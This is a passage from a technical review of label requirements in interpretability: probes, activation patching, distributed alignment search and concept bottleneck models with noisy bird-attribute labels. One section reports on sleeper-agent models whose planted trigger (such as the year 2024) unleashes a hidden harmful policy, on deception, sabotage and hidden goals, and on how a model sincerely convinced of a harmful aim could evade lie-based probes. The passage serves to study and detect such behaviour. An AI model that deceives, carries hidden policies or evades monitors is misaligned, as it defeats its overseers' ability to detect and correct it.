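With ten or fewer positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUC by about 0.05 on data like the training set. With 50 to 150, the AUC hardly changed, although recall rose a little. As with the striped images, extra negatives cannot correct the chance error that comes from having few positives.

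On text messages, the extra negatives lowered recall in both ranges. A plausible explanation is that some of what the probe learned from 1,750 ordinary emails does not apply to text messages. A monitor trained on a company's current conversations could have the same problem when those conversations change.

The spam task was also easier than the small number of positives suggests. Tyagi and Heimersheim wanted to test whether a probe can read information the model already has, so they kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when prompted. The few positives therefore only had to identify which distinction the probe should detect.

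The test sets contained equal numbers of positives and negatives. AUC and recall at a fixed false positive rate don't depend on prevalence, but the share of alarms that are false does, and it can be very high when positives are rare. The five best types of probe were identified from the results themselves, so a researcher with three positives could not have known which five to choose.

Researchers who used all their positives for training would have none left to test their probe. To be 95 per cent confident that a probe detects at least 90 per cent of cases, they would need it to catch all 29 of 29 randomly chosen new positives, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

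Probes may need fewer positive examples to reach the same performance when the language model is larger. This was generally true for spam in a series of Qwen3 models, although on text messages a model with 1.7 billion parameters sometimes did better than one with 4 billion.

### Synthetic positives

When real positive examples are scarce, a language model can generate more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new ones with a different structure. They rejected batches that contained exact duplicates.

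For the five best types of probe, adding enough synthetic emails to double the number of positives worked best. It raised the AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Averaged over all 13 types, tripling worked best. Results got worse when the total reached 10 or 20 times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails.

If each synthetic email only paraphrases a real one, it repeats whatever was unusual about the original, so the average of the positive examples moves no closer to the average of spam in general. The improvement must therefore come from what GPT-4o-mini learned about spam in training. With many synthetic emails, a probe can also learn to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style. This problem was worst for probes that compared each activation with the averages of the two classes, while sparse-autoencoder probes kept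 improving even with large numbers of synthetic emails.

Language models' training data contains a great deal of spam, but it may contain much less about a new kind of misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that an advanced model might in future be the only system able to generate realistic examples of its own misbehaviour. Researchers could not easily check whether those examples were accurate or varied enough.

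### Detecting a planted behaviour without examples of it

A probe can sometimes detect a behaviour without being trained on any examples of it. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents, which are language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. For example, a model may behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but follow a harmful hidden policy when the prompt gives it as 2024. Standard safety training does not reliably remove the hidden policy.

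*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the researchers computed a direction at one layer from training texts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. These texts were general contrast pairs. A pair might consist of the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. The researchers scored each new prompt by projecting the activation at its last token onto this direction. According to *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), the probes achieved an AUC above 0.99 in detecting when a model was about to defect.

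The researchers needed no labelled defections to train the probe, but to measure its AUC they had to know which prompts would make the model defect. They knew this only because they or their colleagues had planted the trigger.

A probe can have a high AUC without having found the model's own variable for defection. If activations vary with standard deviation s in both classes, an AUC of 0.99 requires the class means to be about 3.3s apart along the probe's vector. Suppose this vector is 78 degrees from the direction in which defection shifts the activations, a cosine of 0.2. A shift of 16.5s would still put the means 3.3s apart along the vector. If the shift were only 4s, the AUC would be 0.71. A very rough direction could therefore be enough to detect a planted behaviour that causes an unusually large shift, while a subtler behaviour would require a more accurate direction and more labels.

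Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, suggests that the clean separation may be a by-product of planting the behaviour, and that deception which emerges in ordinary training is unlikely to leave such a clean linear signal. Nobody has yet been able to test this conjecture directly, because researchers have no large collection of naturally deceptive models with known labels. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites a 2025 study that provides some evidence against it. In that study, linear probes detected strategic deception by a 70-billion-parameter model with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The study did not rely on a planted trigger, though researchers still designed the situations in which the model deceived.

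*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* raises a different problem, that of a harmful model that isn't lying. The successful probes depend on a conflict between the model's output and something it represents as true. A model that had come to regard a harmful action as right would have no such conflict. More labelled lies would not help, because they would only improve the estimate of a direction that this model may not use.

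Probes have had mixed results in recent work on models that hide something. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words, but it also cites a 2026 test in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal. Other work it reviews found that different kinds of deception may have different representations, or lie along many directions at once, so it recommends more varied training data and probes that can learn more than one direction.

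In that case, the number of labelled examples matters less than whether they include every kind of deception. If one kind makes up 5 per cent of cases, a researcher needs 59 randomly chosen examples of deception for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of that kind. Twenty-five minimal pairs about a single kind could give a direction that detects that kind very well but misses the others.

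## Locating a variable by swapping activations

Even a probe trained on every kind of deception could track a variable that has no effect on what the model writes. More labels cannot rule this out, because the labels and activations that a probe learns from do not depend on the layers after the one the researcher examines. Those later layers determine whether the variable affects the output. If someone replaced them with layers that ignore the variable, the probe would stay the same.

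Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe relied partly on features with no effect on the next token. Their Gemma model also had features that contributed only to the choice of the next token. Removing these changed the token in 92 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the concept, but hardly affected the probe. For example, the average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 101.8. The separation was less complete for truthfulness, where removing the features that contributed only to the probe changed the token in 25 per cent of prompts.

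### What a swap should do

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, tests whether part of an activation causally affects a network's output. The researcher runs the network on a source input and stores the activation. They then run it on a base input, but replace part of the activation with the same part of the stored one. If that part carries a single variable, the output should change as if only that variable had taken its value from the source input.

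To predict the network's output after a swap, the researcher needs a proposed algorithm, a short program with named intermediate variables. The researcher also swaps the variable's value in the algorithm, and the algorithm's output becomes the pair's counterfactual label. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches this label. A computer can generate the labels once the researcher knows the variables' values for each input. Two hundred labelled messages form 39,800 ordered pairs, though these contain far less information than 39,800 independent examples.

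Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. Its two hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
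|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The proposed algorithm stores x₁ and x₂ as separate variables and then combines them. To test whether h₁ is the variable for x₁, we take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. With x₁ from the source and x₂ from the base, the algorithm computes "1 and 1", so the counterfactual label is "true". In the network, h₁ from the source and h₂ from the base sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is "false". Because the network's answer differs from the counterfactual label, the swap fails and h₁ is not the variable for x₁.

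The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so x₁ varies along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34). To swap only the part of the activation that lies along v, the researcher computes

new activation = h_base + [(h_source − h_base)·v]·v.

Here the source and base activations differ by (0.94, 0.34), and the component of this difference along v is 1. The new activation is (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). Its coordinates sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as predicted.

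The four inputs form 16 ordered pairs, counting each input paired with itself. Swapping along v gives the right answer on all 16, while swapping h₁ fails only on the pair above. A researcher who draws pairs at random needs 47 of them for a 95 per cent chance of including that pair. Copying the whole activation, which locates nothing, gives the right answer on 12 of the 16 pairs, so an IIA of 75 per cent here would not be evidence that the variable had been located.

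The 16 pairs don't determine the direction exactly either. Any direction between about 14 and 23 degrees from the h₁ axis gets all of them right, because each answer shows only whether the sum is above 1.8.

### Learning the subspace

Because nobody can work out the right direction by hand in a large network, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace to swap. DAS multiplies the source and base activations by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects them. It then copies k of the resulting coordinates from source to base, reverses the transformation and runs the remaining layers. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to bring the network's output closer to the counterfactual label.

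One test used a small network that receives four objects and outputs "true" if both the first two and the last two match, or if neither pair does. DAS trained on 640,000 base–source examples for each proposed algorithm. For the algorithm that computes the two comparisons separately, the IIA was 100 per cent in the first layer, compared with 60 and 73 per cent for two methods that match each variable with individual neurons. For an algorithm that only stores the first object, the IIA stayed near chance (50 per cent). The published scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training examples, so they may be somewhat too high.

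In another test, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". With 10,000 training examples, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 100 per cent for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. Geiger and colleagues then searched inside this subspace and found that part of it encoded the identity of a word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. They concluded that the subspace stored the two words and not the relation between them. Even a perfect IIA can therefore leave it unclear what a subspace represents. In the network that compares objects, the same kind of search produced an IIA no better than chance.

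### Twenty thousand pairs for a price comparison

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model a price range and an amount, and asked it to say "yes" only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca answered correctly 85 per cent of the time.

Suppose the base has the amount $1.50 and the range $2.50 to $7.50, while the source has $9.50 and the range $3.50 to $8.50. Both amounts are outside their ranges, so the correct answer to both is "no". One proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the amount is above the lower limit. Copying this variable's value from the source into the base makes the algorithm treat $1.50 as above the lower limit. Since $1.50 is also below the upper limit, the counterfactual label is "yes". Such pairs are especially informative because leaving the base unchanged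 or copying the whole source would still give "no".

For each proposed algorithm, Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 pairs and tested on 1,000. Their version of DAS also learns how many dimensions to swap. The table shows the highest IIA over all the layers and word positions they tried, using the best of three runs.

| Variables in the proposed algorithm | Highest IIA | Approximate baseline |
|---|---|---|
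| Above the lower limit? | 90% | 50% |
| Above the lower limit? Below the upper limit? | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| The whole range | 72% | 60% |

The baseline replaces the learned matrix with a random one. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the limits and does not compute a midpoint.

The learned subspaces also worked on prompts unlike those used for training. One trained on a single price range had an IIA of 94 per cent on that range and 95 per cent on another. When the researchers added irrelevant sentences or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the IIA for the two-limit algorithm fell only from 86 to 83 per cent. In a randomly initialised network of the same size, DAS reached 69 per cent at best, about the same as always giving the most common answer. That figure fell to zero on the changed prompts.

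What the pairs have to determine depends on the size of the subspace. Describing k directions in d dimensions takes kd numbers. But many sets of k directions span the same subspace, and changing from one set to another uses up k² of those numbers. A swap depends only on the subspace, so the number of free parameters is

kd − k² = k(d − k).

In the two-input example, k is 1 and d is 2, so the only free parameter is the angle. Alpaca's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a single direction has 4,095 free parameters. The subspaces that Wu and colleagues found took up 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions. A subspace that takes up 5 per cent, or 205 dimensions, has 205 × 3,891 free parameters, which is about 798,000.

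A yes-or-no label provides at most one bit, so 20,000 pairs are far too few to determine 798,000 parameters. Many other subspaces must fit the training pairs equally well. The test scores show that the subspace DAS found also works on new pairs, but other subspaces might too.

### Steering through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap can produce the predicted output through a pathway the network does not normally use. Its simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units h = (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x, because the third unit passes it on. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would change the output if activated.

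With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, we swap along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third unit. The activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) differ by (4, 0, 4), whose component along v is 4/√2. The new activation is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as a successful swap of x should produce. The activations differ along v because of the disconnected first unit, but the output changes because of the dormant second unit. Copying both units in full from the source gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

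Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something to someone, the model normally predicts "Mary". Earlier work found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this position signal in that feed-forward part and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

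The score for each swap is the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100 per cent the preference disappeared, and above 100 per cent the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

| Part swapped | Feed-forward part | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
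| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward part, removing the component that cannot reach the output eliminated most of the effect. Swapping the whole activation even made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, all three swaps had a strong effect. There, a component is "connected" if the attention heads mainly responsible for choosing the name can read it.

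More pairs would not have exposed the problem, because the feed-forward direction also worked on names, objects and sentence patterns that were absent from training. A pair's label describes only the output, which the swap does shift. The two extra checks can reuse the same pairs. The network's weights show which component of the direction cannot affect the output. In this layer, that component can lie anywhere in a space of at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions.

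In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden units in the three-unit network would make the illusory direction the faithful one. They also consider another reading of the GPT-2 result, in which the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the signal but normally cancel each other out. They find this implausible because nearly every feed-forward layer between two components that exchange a signal would need such a pair. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a variable counts as the model's own if it affects the output only after an intervention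 separates it from whatever cancels it.

### When every algorithm fits

DAS assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version that replaces the matrix R with any learnable invertible function. Such a function could find variables that a network stores nonlinearly, but the test becomes meaningless if the function is unrestricted.

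*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with an unrestricted invertible map, any algorithm for a task achieves an IIA of 100 per cent on any network that solves the task. The theorem requires that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. The network also needs enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

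Roughly, the map can then act as a lookup table. It assigns to each activation the values that the algorithm's variables should have for the input that produced it. After a swap, it converts the new combination of values into an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. The map therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. On a network that met the theorem's conditions, even the midpoint algorithm that Wu and colleagues rejected for Alpaca would score 100 per cent.

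Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's variable records the order of the names. With a flexible neural network as the map, IIA reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models could not do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training. A linear map's score followed the model's performance more closely.

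More labelled pairs do not solve this problem, because every rival algorithm has a map that agrees with all possible pairs. No finite number of labels is enough, just as none is enough when a learned variable may differ from a concept by any invertible function.

Restricting the map to linear subspaces makes some algorithms impossible to fit. A k-dimensional subspace has only k(d − k) free parameters, so it cannot store a separate answer for every combination of inputs. Enough varied pairs can show that no subspace makes the network behave as an algorithm predicts. But the score may also be low because the network stores the variable non-linearly. Even when a linear map scores 100 per cent, other algorithms may fit too. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for evidence that many algorithms can match the same network.

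Restricting the map to be linear doesn't remove all the false successes either. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks and found that IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data. Their learned map passed the ordinary test on new pairs but failed when the names used for testing differed from those used for training. A researcher therefore gains more from testing on a different kind of input than from adding pairs of the same kind. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how flexible a map should be, but they recommend a linear one when there is independent reason to think the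 variable is linear.

### Benchmark results and the number of pairs

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for locating causal variables in language models. DAS did best, while sparse-autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders have also been disappointing in probing. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from non-linear methods. Given the theorem, these improvements are hard to interpret, because a more flexible method may find variables that a linear one misses, or it may do more of the computation itself. Running the method on an untrained model would help distinguish these possibilities.

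The researchers generated training sets of 10,000 to 640,000 examples, but they may not have needed that many. Geiger and colleagues mention optimising the amount of training data as a way to save time, and Wu and colleagues report that accuracy levelled off quickly in successful runs. The variety of examples also matters. Makelov and colleagues found that overfitting was a real concern when the training sentences contained only a few names.

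Knowing how the network works can replace much of the training. Makelov and colleagues also computed a direction from the gradient of the attention heads that choose the name, without training on swaps. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 111.5 per cent, compared with 140.7 per cent for the direction from DAS. The two directions are about 39 degrees apart, so a successful swap does not determine the direction precisely.

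Testing a subspace takes far fewer pairs than learning one. About 66 test pairs for each algorithm are enough for the difference between an IIA of 86 per cent and one of 72 per cent to reach twice its standard error. The engineer could therefore use her labelled messages to estimate a complaint direction as a difference of means, and use swaps only to test it.

A direction that predicts well may still be too inaccurate to use for a swap. If it is at an angle θ to the true direction, a swap along it transfers on average only cos²θ of the difference between the two classes. In the earlier example with 2,048 dimensions, 50 labelled examples per class gave 95 per cent accuracy but an angle of 56 degrees, so a swap would transfer only about 31 per cent of the difference. With 485 examples per class, it would transfer 81 per cent. So the model may still use the concept even if a swap based on 50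 examples fails to change the output.

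## Wrong, missing and correlated labels for bird attributes

The sample sizes calculated so far assume correct labels. But annotators make mistakes and leave questions unanswered, and some concepts occur together so often that a label for one is almost a label for the other. CUB, a common test case for these problems, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), each photograph was labelled by a single crowd worker, who rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite).

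Researchers use CUB to test concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One part of such a model predicts the attributes from the image, and another predicts the species from those attributes alone. Training assigns one unit to each attribute, so nobody has to search for the concept afterwards, but each unit learns only to predict the labels it was trained on.

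Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes and replaced the workers' individual answers with a majority vote for each species. If workers saw black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow got the label "black wings". The models predicted these labels with 97 per cent accuracy and the species with 76 to 80 per cent. Linear probes on an ordinary species classifier predicted the attributes with 91 per cent accuracy.

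### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Suppose half of the birds in a labelled set have a white belly, and annotators mislabel a share e of each class at random. Of the birds labelled "white belly", a share 1 − e really have one. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the true mean activations of the two classes, the expected means of the labelled groups are

(1 − e)·μ₊ + e·μ₋ and e·μ₊ + (1 − e)·μ₋,

and the difference between them is (1 − 2e)·(μ₊ − μ₋).

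Random errors therefore shorten the expected difference of means but don't change its direction. The chance error in the sample means stays about the same, so it grows relative to the difference. Making up for this takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

Errors with a pattern are worse. Suppose that when annotators can't see the belly, they record the colour of the throat instead. If belly and throat colour are independent and each is white in half of the birds, half of these substitute answers are wrong. To produce a share e of wrong labels, annotators must therefore use the throat for a share 2e of the birds. The expected difference of means becomes

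(1 − 2e)·(belly difference) + 2e·(throat difference).

The table shows the results of both calculations for the earlier example, with 2,048 dimensions and classes six standard deviations apart. The last column is for belly and throat differences that are perpendicular and equal in length.

| Wrong labels | Labels needed, if errors are random | Examples per class for a cosine of 0.9, if errors are random | Angle with unlimited labels, if errors follow the throat |
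|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 times | 485 | 0° |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 758 | 14° |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 1,350 | 34° |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 3,030 | 56° |
| 40% | 25 times | 12,100 | 76° |

With 20 per cent of labels wrong in this way, the cosine cannot exceed 0.83 however many birds the annotators label. Testing the vector on new labels from the same annotators would not reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same mistakes. The researcher needs some photographs in which the belly is clearly visible, or annotators who make different mistakes.

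### Flipping the labels of a bottleneck model

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of random errors by flipping 10 to 40 per cent of the attribute labels. It used CUB and AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes. The table shows accuracy when the two parts of the model learn separately.

| Labels flipped | CUB: attributes | CUB: species | AwA2: attributes | AwA2: animal |
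|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

At an attribute accuracy of 85.4 per cent, the model still gets about 16 attributes wrong per bird, compared with four when the labels are correct. The part of the model that predicts the species also learned from flipped labels. In a separate comparison, wrong attribute labels alone did almost as much damage as wrong attribute and species labels together. The errors probably did less damage on AwA2 because it has about 750 photographs per class, while CUB has about 60.

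The errors affected some attributes much more than others. Park and colleagues call an attribute susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23 per cent of attributes were susceptible. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6 per cent on susceptible attributes and 98.6 per cent on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five attributes with the most influence on the prediction were all susceptible. Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible attributes may be more ambiguous, and that rare attributes may be harder to learn from noisy labels. If an attribute is present in 10 per cent of photographs, flipping 10 per cent of labels leaves as many false positives as true positives.

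They tested two remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights w that keep the loss low even after the most harmful small change ε:

minimise over w the maximum of loss(w + ε), where ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

This raised species accuracy on CUB from 50.3 to 54.2 per cent when 20 per cent of labels were flipped, and from 74.3 to 79.0 per cent when none were, so a large part of the benefit has little to do with wrong labels.

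The second remedy is to have a person correct the attributes the model is least certain about. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, correcting the five least certain attributes per photograph raised species accuracy from 50.3 to 71.2 per cent, while correcting five random attributes raised it only to 56.2 per cent. But this takes five new labels for every photograph the model classifies. Correcting attributes also can't repair the part of the model that predicts the species. After training with 40 per cent of labels flipped, the model reached a species accuracy of only 53.1 per cent even when it received the correct value of every attribute.

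### Treating a label as a preference

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the loss instead. For each photograph, the model draws a value for every attribute from its predicted probabilities. Training assumes only that the label is better than the drawn value, not that it is correct. The model changes as in ordinary training if the two differ, and does not change if they agree. When the model gives a label the probability p, the drawn value differs from it with probability 1 − p, so the average update is proportional to (1 − p)² rather than the usual 1 − p.

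They prove that wrong labels distort the update less under this loss, but the loss also weakens the effect of correct labels. Suppose the model gives the right value a probability of 0.9. The pull of a wrong label falls from 0.9 to 0.81, while the pull of a correct label falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The wrong label's pull is therefore 81 times as strong as the correct label's, up from 9 times. If 20 per cent of the labels for similar photographs are wrong, the pulls balance when the model gives the right value a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.80 in ordinary training. This fits the finding that models trained with the new loss tend to be less certain, but it doesn't explain why they are more accurate.

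When Penaloza and colleagues flipped 10 to 40 per cent of attribute labels at random, bottleneck models trained with the new loss lost the least accuracy in predicting the class. The table shows a more realistic test on CUB, where attributes were mislabelled as others in the same related group, such as "brown wings" instead of "red wings".

| Groups with errors | Species accuracy, ordinary loss | Species accuracy, new loss | Attribute AUC, ordinary loss | Attribute AUC, new loss |
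|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

With the new loss, species accuracy hardly fell, while the AUC for the attributes fell from 0.95 to 0.70. These models learned attributes and species together, with correct labels for all the species, so a unit named "red wings" could help identify the species without tracking red wings. Park and colleagues found the same pattern. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, joint training gave an accuracy of 50.1 per cent for species but only 57.3 per cent for attributes. As in the digit tasks, correct predictions don't show that the concepts have their intended meaning.

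### One label for a whole species

The usual CUB labels contain systematic errors even before anyone deliberately flips them. Saralajew and colleagues found that the majority vote for each species matched the workers' answers for individual photographs in about 82 per cent of cases. Counting only the answers that workers called definite raised the figure only to 84 per cent. Some disagreements are workers' mistakes. Others arise because the relevant part of the bird isn't visible, or because males and females of a species look different.

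A model that predicted only the attributes visible in each photograph would therefore match the majority-vote labels about 82 per cent of the time. To reach 97 per cent, a model has to predict attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. In principle, it could score 100 per cent by recognising the species and looking up its attributes in a table.

Saralajew and colleagues tested which part of the bird a model uses to predict each attribute. Their model scored each attribute from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and they checked whether the highest-scoring patch was near the right part of the bird. With majority-vote labels, the patch was near the right part for 80 per cent of head attributes but only 18 per cent of body attributes. The model often used the head to predict the colour of the body, because the head is a good guide to the species. With the workers'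 individual labels, the figures were 59 and 46 per cent. The drop for head attributes may reflect workers' mistakes, but the individual labels also made the head less useful for predicting other attributes.

They also tested a concept embedding model, a variant that represents each attribute with a vector as well as a score. Blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the attribute's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random part did. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19 per cent of cases. Correcting the "yellow belly" score in such a model would therefore mean changing a number that barely depends on the belly.

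### Missing labels

Leaving a label blank when the photograph is unclear requires fewer photographs than guessing. If annotators cannot judge a share u of the photographs and leave those blank, they need 1/(1 − u) times as many photographs to get the same number of labels. If they guess, half of the guesses are wrong, so e is u/2 and the formula for random errors gives 1/(1 − u)². When u is 20 per cent, they need 1.25 times as many photographs if they leave blanks and 1.56 times as many if they guess. Blanks can still cause bias if, for example, white bellies are harder to see than dark ones.

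Majority voting also fills in missing labels. Labelling each of CUB's 5,994 training photographs for 112 attributes would take about 671,000 labels, but a table with one entry per species and attribute has only 22,400, or 3.3 per cent as many. Using the table introduces the errors that Saralajew and colleagues measured.

Semi-supervised bottleneck models are meant to need fewer labels without giving every bird of a species the same ones. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) considers a small set of photographs with attribute labels and a larger set without them. Labelling 10 per cent of CUB's training photographs would mean labelling about 600, or three per species. A method that relies on species to fill in the missing labels could repeat the error of the majority vote, so a fair test would compare its predictions with labels for individual photographs.

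Bottlenecks can also reduce the number of images needed for the main task. Koh and colleagues used ten clinical attributes to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. Their bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays did as well as an ordinary model trained on all of them. They found no comparable reduction on CUB.

If nobody labels a relevant attribute, the model has to do without it or represent it somewhere else. Penaloza and colleagues used photographs of celebrities, sorted into 256 classes by eight yes-or-no attributes, but gave the models labels for only six. If the other two were independent and evenly split, knowing the six exactly would identify the class a quarter of the time. Their ordinary bottleneck model classified 28 per cent of the photographs correctly and the concept embedding model 35 per cent, although both predicted the six labelled attributes about equally well.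 The embedding model's vectors probably carried some information about the two missing attributes.

CUB's attributes are incomplete too. When Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the workers' labels for each photograph, the best one identified the species only 37.5 per cent of the time. A concept embedding model trained on these labels reached 67.5 per cent. A classifier given only that model's attribute scores reached 52.2 per cent, but with access to its vectors it reached 68.6 per cent, so the vectors contained information about species that the scores lacked. The model may need this extra information if the list of attributes is too incomplete for the task, but it can make corrections unreliable. Koh and colleagues point out that if a model has a second route from image to species, changing an attribute's score may leave that attribute active on the other route.

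### Attributes that occur together

Suppose an annotator labels 100 birds, half of which have black wings, and tail colour matches wing colour in 95 of the 100. A probe that detects black tails instead of black wings will still be right on those 95 birds, so only the other five can show that it detects the wrong attribute.

A difference of means also includes the tail, much as the vector for stripes included clothes. If black tails are also present in half of the birds, 95 per cent of birds with black wings have a black tail, compared with 5 per cent of the others. The vector therefore contains 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 of the tail difference. If the wing and tail differences are separate, equally long and perpendicular, the vector is 42 degrees from the wing direction.

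With labels for the tail, a regression on both attributes can correct this by separating their effects, but it relies mainly on the five birds whose wing and tail colours don't match. If each attribute is coded as 1 or −1, the correlation between them is 0.9. With n birds, the variance of the wing coefficient is then σ²/[n·(1 − 0.9²)], where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Choosing equal numbers of birds from the four combinations of wing and tail colour reduces the correlation to zero.

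| Sample | Birds labelled | Birds whose wings and tail differ | Standard error of the wing coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 5 | 0.23σ |
| Equal numbers of each combination | 20 | 10 | 0.22σ |
| Equal numbers of each combination | 100 | 50 | 0.10σ |

So twenty well-chosen birds are as useful as about 105 random ones. In the equal sample, the simple difference of means also points in the right direction on average. But a researcher sampling at random would have to look through about 200 birds to find ten mismatched ones. Equal sampling saves work only if there is a quick way to find them, such as a field guide that lists species with black wings and pale tails. If the researcher has to label all 200 birds to find the ten, a regression on all 200 is more precise.

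Wrong labels make it harder to find birds whose wings and tails differ in colour. Suppose the tail labels are correct but 10 per cent of the wing labels are wrong. Among 100 random birds, about 14 will seem mismatched, though only four or five are. If a second annotator independently labels the wings of those 14 birds, with the same error rate, most of the false cases will disappear, leaving about five apparent mismatches, four of them real.

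Pairs of CUB attributes overlap less than this example suggests. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks the 112 attributes by how much they reveal about the species, minus their average overlap with attributes already chosen. For each of the first 13, the average overlap is below 0.05, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for yes-or-no attributes. However, the ranking favours attributes with little overlap, and a low average can still include one very similar pair.

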